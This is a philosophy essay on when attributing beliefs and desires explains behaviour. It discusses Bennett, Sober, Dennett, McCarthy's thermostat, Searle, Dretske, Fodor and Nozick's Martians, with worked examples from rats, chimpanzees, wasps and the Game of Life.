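The inner state reduces the number of links only when (m − 1)(n − 1) is greater than 1. The tentacled animal has only one chemical and one movement, so an inner state would add a link.

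The last row of the table is awkward for Bennett. An animal that gives the same warning call on ten kinds of evidence satisfies his unity condition, but adding an inner state makes the description of its behaviour longer. Bennett could reply that he was not counting links. If we attribute to the animal the belief that a predator is near, we can predict that it would also call on an eleventh kind of evidence, which we could not do from ten separate links, provided that the pattern is more than a coincidence. This seems right, but the case for a belief here then rests on new predictions rather than on a shorter description.

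An inner state can simplify an explanation without being mental. Suppose three streams fill a reservoir and three channels carry water out of it. Mentioning the water level lets us replace nine links between streams and channels with six links to and from the level, but nobody thinks the level is a desire. Thirst looks more like a desire because, unlike the water level, it combines with what a rat has learned. A thirsty rat will go left if it has found water on the left, and right if it has found water on the right.

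#### Testing for the inner state

The philosopher Elliott Sober has argued that positing an inner state can do more than reduce the number of links in a model. *Black box inference* (1998) proposes a way to test a model with such a state against a model without one. Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, explains why this test needs more than one response. If we record only how often a stimulus produces a single response, we cannot tell from the data whether there was an intermediate step, but we may be able to if we record two responses.

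Suppose we keep 100 rats without water for the same number of hours, and half then press the bar rapidly and half drink bitter water. If deprivation affects the two responses separately, about 25 rats should do both. Now suppose that deprivation makes only half the rats thirsty, that a thirsty rat has an 80% chance of each response, and that any other rat has a 20% chance of each. Half the rats will still press rapidly and half will still drink bitter water, but about 34 will do both (32 of the thirsty rats and 2 of the others). This correlation is evidence for a shared inner state, but it does not show that the state is thirst, because some rats may be more energetic than others. The test also fails if deprivation makes every rat equally thirsty, because thirst then cannot explain differences between the rats.

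Researchers have used similar reasoning to ask whether chimpanzees have beliefs about what other chimpanzees see. Whiten (1996), in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, points out that nobody observes another's mind directly, so mind-reading must be a special kind of behaviour-reading. So the question is whether the ape groups many different situations under one state, such as "he has seen the food".

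Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, applies this to experiments by Hare and colleagues, in which a low-ranking chimpanzee chose which food to go for while a dominant one was present. The low-ranking animal tended to take food that an opaque barrier hid from the dominant, but a transparent barrier made no difference. The low-ranking animal was also more willing to take food if the dominant had not been there when the experimenters put the food out, even if a different dominant had been there.

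Sober compares two models of these results. One includes separate beliefs about opaque barriers, transparent barriers and who was present, and has six adjustable probabilities. The other has only two, for the chance that the chimpanzee takes food it believes the dominant has seen and the chance that it takes food it believes the dominant has not seen. He scores them with the Akaike Information Criterion, which estimates how well a model will predict new data. The score is the logarithm of the probability of the existing data under the model's best fit, minus the number of adjustable parameters. The six-parameter model therefore scores higher only if its best fit makes the data more than about 55 times (e⁴) as probable as the two-parameter model's best fit does.

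This changes how we should apply Bennett and Dennett's shared rule of preferring the explanation that attributes less to the animal. Sober thinks that the number of parameters matters, not whether the states are "higher" or "lower", so an explanation that attributes a more sophisticated belief can be the simpler one. But the result depends on which rival explanation we compare it with. The chimpanzee might instead use a single rule about whether there was a clear line from the dominant's eyes to the food. That model would also have two parameters and would fit about equally well, without attributing any beliefs about what the dominant had seen. Clatterbuck, in *Using causal models to think about mindreading*, argues that model selection shows the advantages of intervening variables but does not give us a way to test for them.

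### A marble in a bowl

If you let go of a marble anywhere inside a smooth bowl, it rolls about and comes to rest at the bottom. Unlike the stone on the ledge, it seems to reach the same end by many routes, and it returns if you push it away.

However, the marble does not satisfy the unity condition. When it is a small distance r from the centre of a bowl with radius of curvature R, gravity pulls it back along the slope with a force of about mgr/R, where m is the marble's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The same formula covers every starting point, because only the distance and direction change. A slow marble will come to rest against a low ridge glued across the bowl, as the filings rest against the card.

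Ernest Nagel gave a different reply to cases like this in *Teleology Revisited*, a set of lectures from 1977. He held that the variables that control the outcome in a goal-directed system are independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment does not by itself fix the values of the others. Body temperature, for example, depends on both air temperature and sweating, but hot air does not by itself make a person sweat. That takes a working body, and a drug can stop someone sweating in a hot room. The marble's variables are not independent, because the shape of the bowl and the marble's position together determine the force on it.

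Nagel's requirement separates goal-directed systems from merely stable ones, and so explains why returning to the same place is not enough for having a goal. But it is much easier to satisfy than Bennett's. A thermostat meets it, because the switch is independent of the room's temperature until somebody wires it up. Sweating is also directed at a goal, but it involves no belief about the weather. We therefore still need something like the unity condition to separate wanting from regulation.

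### The digger wasp

The female *Sphex* wasp's behaviour looks intelligent until someone interferes with it. She paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes inside as if to check that all is well, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in again without it. In the best-known version of the story, the experimenter does this 40 times and the wasp never takes the cricket straight in. Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an example of behaviour that looks thoughtful but is a fixed routine.

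The evidence is weaker than the story suggests. Fred Keijzer traced its history in *The Sphex Story* (2013) and found that the results were mixed from the start. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported the 40 repetitions in 1879, but he also tested wasps from another colony, which stopped checking after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. Later experimenters also got mixed results. Keijzer objects that cognitive scientists kept retelling the story without the conflicting results, as evidence that insect behaviour is rigid.

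Even if every wasp behaved like the one in the story, this would tell us about only one of the wasp's routines. If a cricket at the entrance always triggers an inspection, we can explain the inspection without saying that the wasp believes something might be wrong inside. But she might still want to feed her young, if she finds burrow sites, hunts and gets home by varied means. Bennett imagines "frozen" creatures with a huge number of fixed routines, which all help them towards some goal and which they cannot change through experience. They would be in trouble as soon as their surroundings changed, but he thinks we could still explain their behaviour by beliefs and desires, as long as they had evolved the routines because of that goal.

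### What flexibility is for

If fixed routines can work so well, why does any animal have more than that? In *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996), Peter Godfrey-Smith proposes that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with complexity in its environment. He calls this the environmental complexity thesis. An environment is complex, in his sense, if it can be in many different states, and this matters to an animal if different states require different actions.

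Flexible behaviour is useful when conditions vary, but only if the animal can tell reliably enough what they are. Suppose an animal's food is in the trees on 90% of days and on the ground on the rest, and a smell each morning indicates which, with 80% accuracy. An animal that always climbs will eat on 90% of days, while one that follows the smell will eat on only 80%. If the food is instead in the trees on half the days, always climbing will work on only 50% of days, while following the smell will still work on 80%.

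If the thesis is correct, it helps Bennett with the problem of coincidence. Natural selection would have favoured an animal's various ways of getting food because together they fed it in varied conditions, and this gives us a reason to expect it to cope with conditions we have not yet seen it in. The thesis also suggests why stones did not evolve flexible behaviour. A stone's environment varies too, with rain and frost, but stones do not reproduce, so selection could not have favoured those that responded well to such changes.

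One objection to the thesis is that it overstates the role of the outside world. Keijzer and others have argued that early nervous systems may have evolved largely to coordinate the animal's own body. To swim, a jellyfish has to coordinate the contraction of the muscle around its bell, and it would have to do so even if the water were the same everywhere. This is a good reason to doubt that dealing with a complex environment explains why nervous systems exist. It is less damaging to the thesis as an account of belief, because a signal that spreads round the bell can coordinate the muscle, and we can explain that without mentioning beliefs.

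## Whether a thermostat has beliefs

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts when heated, so the strip bends as the room's temperature changes. When the room is cold enough, the strip touches an electrical contact and the heating comes on, staying on until the room is warm enough for the strip to pull away. The two temperatures are usually set slightly apart so that the heating doesn't keep switching on and off. With a setting of 20 °C and a gap of two degrees, the heating comes on at 19 °C and goes off at 21 °C, and in between it stays as it was.

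In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979) attributed three beliefs to a thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also gave it one goal, that the room be OK. In his account, the thermostat signals the furnace when it believes the room is too cold or too hot. He attributed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on.

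McCarthy granted that nobody needs to attribute beliefs to thermostats in order to study them, and he said thermostats have beliefs partly to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy. But he also had a practical reason for asking when a machine has beliefs, because he wanted to build programs that could get information from people and other machines. A program that plans trips, for example, would have to work out what a travel agent knows. The thermostat was simple enough to show what attributing a belief involves.

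### Legitimate and useful attributions

According to McCarthy, attributing beliefs to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or repair or improve it. Attributing beliefs is most straightforward for machines we understand fully, such as thermostats, but most useful for things we understand badly.

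McCarthy also gives criteria for judging a whole set of beliefs at once. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible and should change sensibly as the machine senses new things. Its behaviour should make sense as a way of reaching its goals. We should attribute only the beliefs needed to explain what it does, which means none for a stone that just lies there. The thermostat's three beliefs meet these criteria well. Complexity is not one of the criteria, and he remarks that cars are more complex than thermostats but that it is hard to attribute beliefs or goals to a car.

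It is less clear that the thermostat meets his condition for legitimacy. If we hear that a woman believes her living room is too cold, we expect her to put on a jumper, close a window or complain, depending on what else she believes and wants. All we learn from the same statement about a thermostat is that its contact is closed.

In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), McCarthy explains that it is useful to say a dog wants to go out because the statement is connected with the many things a dog may do to show it, with predictions about the dog, and with the state of its nervous system. The statement isn't shorthand for any one of these. "The thermostat believes the room is too cold", by contrast, looks very much like shorthand for the position of a strip of metal.

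In the same article, McCarthy distinguishes good anthropomorphism from bad. Someone who shouts that a computer terminal hates him, and hits it, is still being silly. But McCarthy says that attributing human characteristics to a machine is a good idea when it expresses something we could not express as conveniently otherwise. For example, the instructions for an electric blanket warn that if you put the control on a radiator, it will "think" the whole room is hot and make your bed too cold. McCarthy would have accepted the word without quotation marks. He admits that the case is extreme, since most people can understand a thermostat without the word "think". His rule is close to the practical reading of the explanatory test, with convenience as the measure of how well a description works.

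### The same predictions twice

The obvious alternative to McCarthy's description is a mechanical rule that switches the heating on below the setting and off above it (allowing for the gap). The table compares the two for a thermostat set to 20 °C. The last two cases are McCarthy's.

| Situation | Mechanical rule | Mental description | Heating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room at 18 °C | Strip is below 19 °C, so the contact closes | It believes the room is too cold | Comes on |
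| Room at 22 °C | Strip is above 21 °C, so the contact opens | It believes the room is too hot | Goes off |
| Room at 20 °C | Strip is in the gap, so nothing changes | It believes the room is OK | Stays as it was |
| Room at 18 °C, candle under the thermostat | Strip is above 21 °C, so the contact opens | It falsely believes the room is too hot | Goes off |
| Room at 18 °C, wires to the furnace cut | Contact closes, but no signal gets through | It believes the room is too cold but can't act on it | Stays off |

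Mistakes, such as digging at leaves, gave the fox's beliefs an explanatory role. The thermostat also makes a mistake in the candle case, but although the temperature of the room no longer predicts what it does, the temperature of the strip always does. No single measurement at the fox's nose or ears would predict everything it does to catch mice.

McCarthy wants to say that the thermostat with cut wires still knows the room is too cold, since this could help someone repair it. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, one suggestion was that the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, and another was that the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither thermostat was wrong. The system had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck. The mental vocabulary separates a mistake from a failure to act, but so does asking whether a sensor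 is misreading or a valve is jammed.

The household then turned the whole system off until the house had cooled, and let both floors warm up together. McCarthy notes that the system was physically capable of doing the same, though it lacked "the knowledge or the will". A person who wanted the house to be comfortable might well have thought of it. So if we take the thermostat's goal seriously, we expect it to do things that a thermostat never does. To predict correctly what it does, we have to limit it to three beliefs, one goal and one way of acting, which rewrites the mechanical rule in mental terms, much as we did with the stone and Newton's law.

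McCarthy's better argument is that the three beliefs stay the same across all possible thermostats, while the mechanisms vary. One thermostat may use a metal strip and another an electronic sensor, and a purely physical description would miss what they share. But the mechanical rule also covers them all once we drop the mention of a strip. This design-stance description is all we need to set a thermostat or predict what an unfamiliar one will do. If the thermostat breaks, we switch to the physical stance and look for the broken part. We don't need the intentional stance for any of this. The thermostat also fails Bennett's unity condition because it has only one kind of input and one kind of output, so positing an inner state would not reduce the number of links between them. It is still a closer case than the stone, because the belief description and the mechanical rule are about equally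 short and accurate.

Hardly any of McCarthy's reasons for attributing beliefs to computer programs apply to a thermostat, which we can understand by taking off the cover. Even someone with a complete listing of a program usually can't see what state it is in at a given moment. Simulating the program might be a billion times too slow, and no finite number of simulations would establish some general facts about it. The program's beliefs may also be easier to understand than its listing and closer to what the designer had in mind, which helps with finding errors.

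Ascribing beliefs can help explain the time-sharing systems of the 1970s, which divided one large computer among many users. If the system won't run someone's program, perhaps it believes that he has just had a turn, that he has used up his quota, or that the program needs something unavailable. McCarthy says that people can often test these hypotheses with surprisingly little knowledge of how the system works internally.

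### Searle's objection that beliefs become too cheap

The best-known objection to McCarthy's view that a thermostat can be said to have beliefs is in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle was arguing against "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and that its program explains how minds work. He says a science of the mind must distinguish mental systems from others. If the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in the same sense as our spouses and children do, then "the mind is everywhere", and the theory can't explain how a mind differs from a thermostat or a liver.

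Searle asks what it would take for the thermostat to have real beliefs, which might be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious. He thinks it is plainly not a candidate. We say that it "perceives" changes in temperature only because tools are extensions of our purposes, so we describe them metaphorically in the terms we use for ourselves. He acknowledges that he asserts his main point without argument. In his view, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false.

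Part of Searle's objection does not apply to McCarthy, who had said that most machines capable of problem solving seem to have beliefs. Searle extends this claim to telephones, tape recorders and light switches. McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he did not mean all machinery. He thought it useful to attribute beliefs to a system only when someone's knowledge of it is best expressed that way, which is only sometimes true of thermostats. For example, telling a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot makes good use of concepts the child already has. McCarthy had also proposed attributing mental qualities one at a time, so a thermostat could have three beliefs without having a mind.

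The child is a weak example because an engineer has no use for the same description. Dennett calls the description a "crutch" for people who are not good with machines, but he rejects the idea that a thing could be a believer from one observer's point of view and not from a cleverer observer's. McCarthy's reply therefore works on the practical reading of the explanatory test, which requires only that the child find the description helpful. But Searle was asking whether the thermostat really has beliefs. That question falls under the constitutive reading, and the description's usefulness to the child does not settle it.

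McCarthy also compares thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would have invented numbers just to count sets with one member or none, but we still include 0 and 1 in the number system. The comparison only partly works, because arithmetic needs 0 and 1 (without 0, we could not subtract 5 from 5), whereas a theory of belief could leave out thermostats with no obvious gap. The comparison does support using thermostats as a simple test case while developing the theory.

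Searle's starting point, that thermostats have no beliefs, is also open to challenge. People once thought it obvious that whales were fish, and zoologists were right to reject that view because classing whales as mammals explains a great deal, including why they have lungs and produce milk. Anyone who claims that thermostats have beliefs needs to show a comparable gain, and McCarthy himself calls the gain "modest".

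### Dennett's enriched thermostat

Dennett answers by asking what we would have to add to a thermostat to make it a more convincing believer. He first grants it, for the sake of argument, about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, that the boiler is on, and that if it wants the room warmer it should turn on the boiler.

Crediting a thermostat with beliefs about heat or a boiler is too generous, because it has no concept of either. Dennett therefore replaces the words with letters. The thermostat can believe that the A is too F, and that if it wants the A to be less F it should do K. Nothing inside it determines what the letters stand for. If we connected the same control mechanism to a float and a valve, it would regulate the water in a tank, and with other attachments it could regulate the speed of a train. Its states are about heat only because someone connected it to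 a heat sensor and a boiler.

Dennett then improves it in stages.

1. He gives it more ways of learning about the temperature. It gets a sort of eye that can pick out people huddled up and shivering, and an ear, so that people can tell it how cold they are.
2. He adds some knowledge of geography. If it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold.
3. He gives it more to do. It chooses the fuel for the boiler, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer, and checks the weather stripping around the doors.

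Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything else. The original mechanism could control a water tank, but nothing in a tank corresponds to shivering occupants or a fuel dealer who delivers late. The device's internal states also have more roles, because it can now conclude that the room is cold from several kinds of evidence and use that conclusion in several decisions. Eventually its states have only one practical interpretation, although others always remain possible in principle.

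McCarthy compared attributing beliefs to solving a cryptogram. We can never prove that a solution is the only one, but we almost never find two unless the message is very short. Dennett thinks this supports his point, because a bare thermostat is like a coded message of three or four letters, which could mean almost anything.

Something needs more than a fit with one niche to count as having beliefs. A key fits only one lock, and nobody would say that it has beliefs about the lock. Dennett's enriched thermostat also responds when its surroundings change, by going into a new state that suits them, whereas a key in the wrong lock doesn't turn.

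McCarthy's main idea in *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (1983) was similarly to elaborate the thermostat until it is hard to say what we know about it without mental terms. The finished article imagines a home climate controller that knows what temperature each family member likes and works out compromises when several of them are in a room. If your room is too hot, the controller may have confused you with Grandpa, or it may think he matters more and be keeping the room warm in case he comes in. A child who couldn't read the technical manual could still ask someone to "tell it Grandpa's not here now". The controller is much better evidence than the candle that mental terms are useful, because the rule "below the setting, switch on" no longer predicts what it does.

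Dennett concludes that there is "no magic moment" between the simple thermostat and a system that really represents the world around it. Fancier thermostats have more demanding representations than simple ones, household robots would have still more demanding ones, and people are further along the same scale. The differences are of degree, but he adds that they are so great that we learn very little about how a person works from knowing how a thermostat works.

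### Off the bottom of the scale

Bennett accepts that thermostats resemble thinking animals in an abstract way, and that the resemblance is worth pointing out. He uses a thermostat to illustrate how belief, desire and behaviour fit together. It "wants" the room warmer, "thinks" that closing the switch will achieve this, and so closes it. But he denies that this resemblance justifies attributing beliefs to the thermostat.

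Chemical explanations of behaviour are generally deeper and more precise than mental ones, so Bennett asks why we should ever prefer the mental ones. One answer is that we often don't know the chemistry. Another is that we need no justification because we can look at things however we please, and this is the answer that allows us to attribute beliefs to thermostats. Bennett's own answer is the unity condition. An animal that seeks food in many ways meets this condition, but a thermostat does not. He thinks people may feel that it is simply wrong to talk about a thermostat's beliefs because they see that it fails the condition.

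This makes having beliefs a matter of degree for Bennett too, but he points out that with any matter of degree, some things can not qualify at all. There is no exact number of grains at which a pile of sand becomes a heap, but a single grain is still not a very small heap. Dennett's series of improvements shows that there is no sharp line between thermostats and people, and Bennett can accept that without attributing any beliefs to the simple thermostat.

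Bennett also finds support in Dennett's own writing about animals, where Dennett says that confirming a much too simple mechanical explanation "really does disconfirm" the fancy mental one. Nobody doubts the very simple mechanical explanation of the thermostat, so by this standard we should reject the claim that it has beliefs.

Some of the disagreement is about what the scale measures. The thermostat scores a little if the scale measures how specific a system's connection with the world is, because it is at least connected to one particular boiler. The explanatory test instead measures how much a mental description adds to a mechanical one. On that measure the thermostat scores nothing, or almost nothing, which is where Bennett puts it.

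### Dretske: why the strip controls the furnace

Fred Dretske used a different test for belief in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. The strip in a thermostat indicates the temperature, since how far it bends depends on how warm it is. Dretske asked whether the strip controls the furnace because it indicates the temperature.

Dretske's answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of cause, which *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* illustrates with a computer. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are structuring causes, because they are why moving the mouse has that effect. In the thermostat, the triggering cause is the drop in temperature, and the structuring cause is the engineer who wired the strip to the furnace. The engineer chose the strip because it indicates temperature, so what it indicates helps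 explain the wiring, but only through the engineer's beliefs and purposes.

Through learning, an internal state can come to control behaviour without an engineer. Suppose a dog hears a tin opener, wanders into the kitchen and finds food. After this has happened many times, the brain state that indicates the tin opener makes the dog run to the kitchen. On Dretske's account, that state came to control the dog's running because of what it indicated, and nobody else's beliefs about the state were involved. What an animal represents can therefore explain its behaviour, even though electrical and chemical events in its brain trigger each movement.

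One difficulty is that the rewards alone seem to explain the connection in the dog's brain. If the sound had come before food thirty times by luck, the same connection would have formed, even though the sound did not reliably indicate food. Dretske could reply that the thirty rewards were not luck. They happened because people open tins when they feed their dogs, so this regularity explains the connection by explaining the rewards. But then what the state indicates has its effect only indirectly, through the rewards, and the strip's link with temperature also had its effect indirectly, through the engineer. Dretske can still insist that the two cases differ because the strip's link worked through somebody else's mind. If so, whether a thing has beliefs depends on its history, and we could predict two devices equally well in mental terms even though only one of them had beliefs.

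### Fodor: paramecia and presents

Jerry Fodor discussed the same slippery slope in his 1986 paper "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations". A paramecium is a single-celled creature that swims towards some conditions and away from others. If we explain what people do by saying that they represent the world, it is hard to see why we shouldn't say the same about paramecia, and then about thermostats.

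Fodor proposed that people differ from thermostats in the properties they respond to. A thermostat responds to temperature, which figures in laws of nature, such as the law that metals expand when heated. People also respond to properties that figure in no such law, such as being a birthday present. Presents can be made of anything, and being presents gives them no physical effects in common. A child can still pick out the presents in a pile of parcels. She notices things that do figure in laws, such as the light reflected from the wrapping paper, and uses them and what she knows about birthdays to infer which parcels are presents. According to Fodor, that kind of inference requires mental representations.

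However, some very simple machines seem to pass Fodor's test. A vending machine accepts pound coins and rejects most other things, yet whether a metal disc is a genuine pound coin depends on who minted it, and no law of nature refers to the Royal Mint. Fodor could say that the machine responds only to properties such as weight and diameter, and would accept a metal disc that matched a coin in those respects. But by his own account the child also responds to presents by way of lawful properties, and an empty box in wrapping paper would fool her. We could describe her response, too, as a long chain of reactions to light and sound.

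We can better distinguish the child from the machine by her ability to use new kinds of evidence. She might shake the box, read the label or ask her father. This is the varied behaviour that Bennett required, and once we require it too, it is no longer clear why the test needs to mention laws of nature. Fodor's test also ranks the two machines oddly. It excludes the thermostat and may let in the vending machine, although Bennett says that, of the two, only the thermostat illustrates the structure of belief and desire.

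## Whether a complete physics would make human minds redundant too

A stone's desire to reach the ground is redundant because mechanics already predicts what the stone does. But people are made of the same kinds of particles as stones. Suppose someone knew the state of every particle in a woman's body and in the hall around her, and could do the calculations. Without mentioning rain or her beliefs about it, they could apparently predict that her hand would close on the umbrella. (Quantum physics might give them only probabilities, but knowing her beliefs would not improve those either.) Her beliefs would then fail the explanatory test for the same reason as the stone's desire.

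Anyone who accepts the test seems to have two possible responses, both unattractive. She can conclude that nobody believes or wants anything. Or she can say that the test compares mental descriptions only with others that we are able to use. But then people have minds only because our ability to do physics is limited, and stones might have wanted things until Newton published his laws of motion in 1687. The problem does little harm to the practical reading of the test, but it threatens the other two.

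### Nozick's Martians

Robert Nozick put the objection to Dennett as a story. Vastly more intelligent beings arrive from Mars and understand us as easily as engineers understand thermostats. They see the brokers and bids of the stock market as clouds of subatomic particles. They can predict, days ahead, which ink marks will appear on the paper tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average, without treating anyone as believing or wanting anything. If we are not believers from their point of view, then a person is a believer only in relation to an observer, just as a person is a foreigner only in relation to somebody else.

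Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something perfectly objective. He imagines them watching a stockbroker who decides to order 500 shares of General Motors, and predicting exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks. But he could have moved his fingers differently or chosen other words, or somebody else could have placed the order, without changing what the market did next. A Martian who knew only the broker's actual movements would not know which features of them mattered. Dennett compares this to a spark plug. Many different devices can fit the socket and do the job, and nobody understands an engine without realising this.

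The Martians could find out, though, by repeating the calculation with the broker using his other hand and seeing that the same marks appeared on the tape. After enough repetitions, they would have one long list of movements that lead to the same result and another of movements that do not. But they would have difficulty saying what the items on the first list have in common. That list includes a telephone call in English and a typed message from a different office, but not a call that differs from the first only in the word "sell". Its items share no physical feature that the others lack. They are all ways of ordering 500 shares, and to group them that way, the Martians would need the idea of what a buyer wants, or some other idea that sorts the movements in the same way.

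The Martians can predict every particular event, but they leave out a general truth about which changes would have made a difference. This truth would hold even if nobody found it useful, so it is a fact and not just a convenience. But it doesn't add anything to the world beyond what their physics describes, since it follows from that physics and they could work it out case by case.

There are truths like this about stones too. If we rearrange the crystals inside the stone before throwing it from the cliff at 5 m/s, it still lands 10 metres out. But Newton's law, which is short and simple, already shows that the crystals don't matter. As with lightning, we should compare a mental description with a non-mental one that covers the same range of cases about as briefly. Newton's law gives us such a description of the stone, but so far as anyone knows, there is none for the broker. The Martians'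 calculation doesn't qualify, because it covers only one exact set of movements at a time.

This suggests a better reading of the explanatory test. A non-mental description explains something "as well" as a mental one only if it also captures what would have happened in other circumstances. On this reading, whether we have minds doesn't depend on our ignorance, because our ignorance doesn't determine which short descriptions exist. Stones didn't want anything before 1687, for example, because Newton's law was already true of them, even though nobody had written it down.

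### Mrs Gardner's telephone call

Dennett adds a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both observe Mrs Gardner answering the telephone in her kitchen. Her side of the call suggests that somebody dear to her is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and to drive carefully. The human predicts that within an hour a large metal vehicle with rubber tyres will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one holding a paper bag containing a bottle.

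The Martian makes the same prediction, but he needs far more information. He has to work out, for example, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away, because otherwise it would hit another vehicle whose course he has plotted over hundreds of metres. The human knows nothing about the junction. Her success looks like magic to the Martian, because he can't see how she knew that the person who got out at the wine shop would get back into the car.

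She succeeds because the outcome is stable even when the details change. If a road is closed, the driver will take another, and if the first shop has sold out, he will probably try a second. Dennett contrasts this with the legend of a servant who meets Death in Baghdad and flees to Samarra, where Death already had an appointment with him. Fatalists think some outcomes will happen however people scheme to avoid them. Dennett calls them "almost right", because patterns in human affairs do survive a lot of disturbance. In Mrs Gardner's case, though, the outcome is stable because people scheme to bring it about.

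Dennett admits that the story has a flaw. The Martian is competing with the human, so he must already think of her as having beliefs and wanting to win, and it is hard to see how he could miss that Mrs Gardner has them too. Dennett suggests that the human might have learned Martian and disguised herself as a Martian, but he thinks the more important point is that intelligent beings who observe and predict cannot avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves.

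A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford raised a better objection. The Martian could include the human in his calculations, and would then predict her prediction as well. Dennett concedes this, but says that her words would appear in the Martian's results as if on a Ouija board, and that the Martian would still be baffled that something so cut off from the car could produce a true sentence about it.

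This seems to overstate the mystery. The driver's brain produced both the sounds in Mrs Gardner's telephone and, later, the turns of the steering wheel. The Martian can trace both back to it, so he can explain why the human's prediction matched what the car did. But he has no reason to expect a match the next time somebody rings home, with a different driver and a different car, unless he does the whole calculation again. The contest therefore supports only the same conclusion as the stockbroker's order.

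### Noisy dots and real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains more exactly what it is to miss a pattern. He prints six small pictures, which he calls frames, each with 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. The same program produced all six by printing ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row, which makes five black squares. It also added random errors, or "noise". One frame has hardly any noise, and the squares are obvious. In the noisiest frame, nobody can see them.

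To send someone one of these frames, we could give the colour of every dot, which takes one bit per dot, or 900 bits. Dennett calls this the bit map, and it works equally well for any picture. We could also send the rule about black and white dots with a list of exceptions. Dennett says that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He takes the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a random series as one with no description shorter than the series itself.

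The number of bits saved depends on how many exceptions there are. The obvious way to list them is to number the dots and send the numbers of the wrong ones. Each number takes 10 bits, since 9 bits can distinguish only 512 dots. With 1% noise there are about 9 exceptions, which take 90 bits to list. With 10% noise there are about 90, which take 900 bits, so we save nothing.

A better code uses short signals for common events and long ones for rare events. In the best possible code, an event with probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits on average. With 1% noise, each exception costs about 6.64 bits and each correct dot about 0.0145 bits. (A dot can cost less than one bit because a single signal can cover a long run of correct dots.) The total is

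9 × 6.64 + 891 × 0.0145 ≈ 73 bits.

Dennett states the principle without doing the sums, but standard information theory gives these results for different amounts of noise.

| Noise | Expected exceptions | Bits to record them | Saving on the 900-bit map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

We also have to send the rule. If that takes 40 bits, the saving disappears at about 38% noise, and at 50% the rule makes the message longer than the bit map. By Dennett's definition, the noisiest frame does not contain the squares, even though the same program made it.

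Whether a pattern exists doesn't depend on whether anyone notices it. If we rewrote one of the noisy frames as a string of letters and digits, each standing for four dots, hardly anyone would see a pattern in it, but the short description would still exist. An observer's ability to find a pattern also depends on skill. Expert chess players can recall a position from a real game after a glance, but do much worse when someone has placed the pieces at random.

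### A world with a complete physics

John Conway's Game of Life is a world whose physics we know completely. It is a grid of square cells, each either on or off, and time passes in ticks. At each tick, every cell follows the same rule, which depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on at the next tick. Otherwise it will be off. There are no other laws and no hidden facts, so anyone patient enough can do what the Martian does and work out every future state of the grid from its current state and the physics alone.

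A "glider" is a group of five cells that recovers its shape every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. To find out where a lone glider will be after 400 ticks, we can divide 400 by 4 and move it 100 cells along the diagonal. Someone who used only the rule would get the same answer, but she would have to apply the rule about 10,000 times, even if she ignored everything outside the five-by-five block around the glider. Unless she noticed the glider, she also would not know that every other glider with a clear path moves the same distance in 400 ticks.

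Mathematicians have proved that such shapes can form a working computer, which could play chess. The machine would need about 10¹³ cells, and with cells a millimetre wide the screen would be 3 kilometres across. Someone who recognised the machine could predict its next configuration by working out the best chess move. Dennett contrasts this with calculating the states of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. The prediction could be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might drift in and break the machine.

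This example is a better reply to Nozick than the stockbroker, because the chess description is useful even though the physics is fully known. A person could know the rule, see every cell, and still learn something new by recognising that the thing was playing chess.

However, more than one pattern may be real. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones have each worked out what Ella believes and wants, and that their accounts mostly agree but sometimes give different predictions, even about whether she will kill herself. If she does and Jones predicted otherwise, he can treat it as noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. As long as both predict her well over the years, Dennett thinks, there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. This gives the objector part of what he wanted, since the choice between the two accounts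 would be up to the observer. But both accounts must still predict Ella better than chance, and an observer can't make an account do that by choosing it. Dennett contrasts this with the patterns astrologers see, which people have got rich by selling but not by betting on.

A better non-mental description of people might also turn up. The philosopher Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find one and thinks we will then conclude that beliefs do not exist. Dennett calls this a hunch. He grants that a fully detailed description of the brain would predict some of what we now treat as noise, but it might be so long that it was hardly better than a bit map. If neuroscientists found a short description that covered the same cases as talk of beliefs with fewer errors, the explanatory test would count against beliefs. A complete physics would therefore not make human minds redundant, but a discovery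 of this kind could.

### Whether compression is enough

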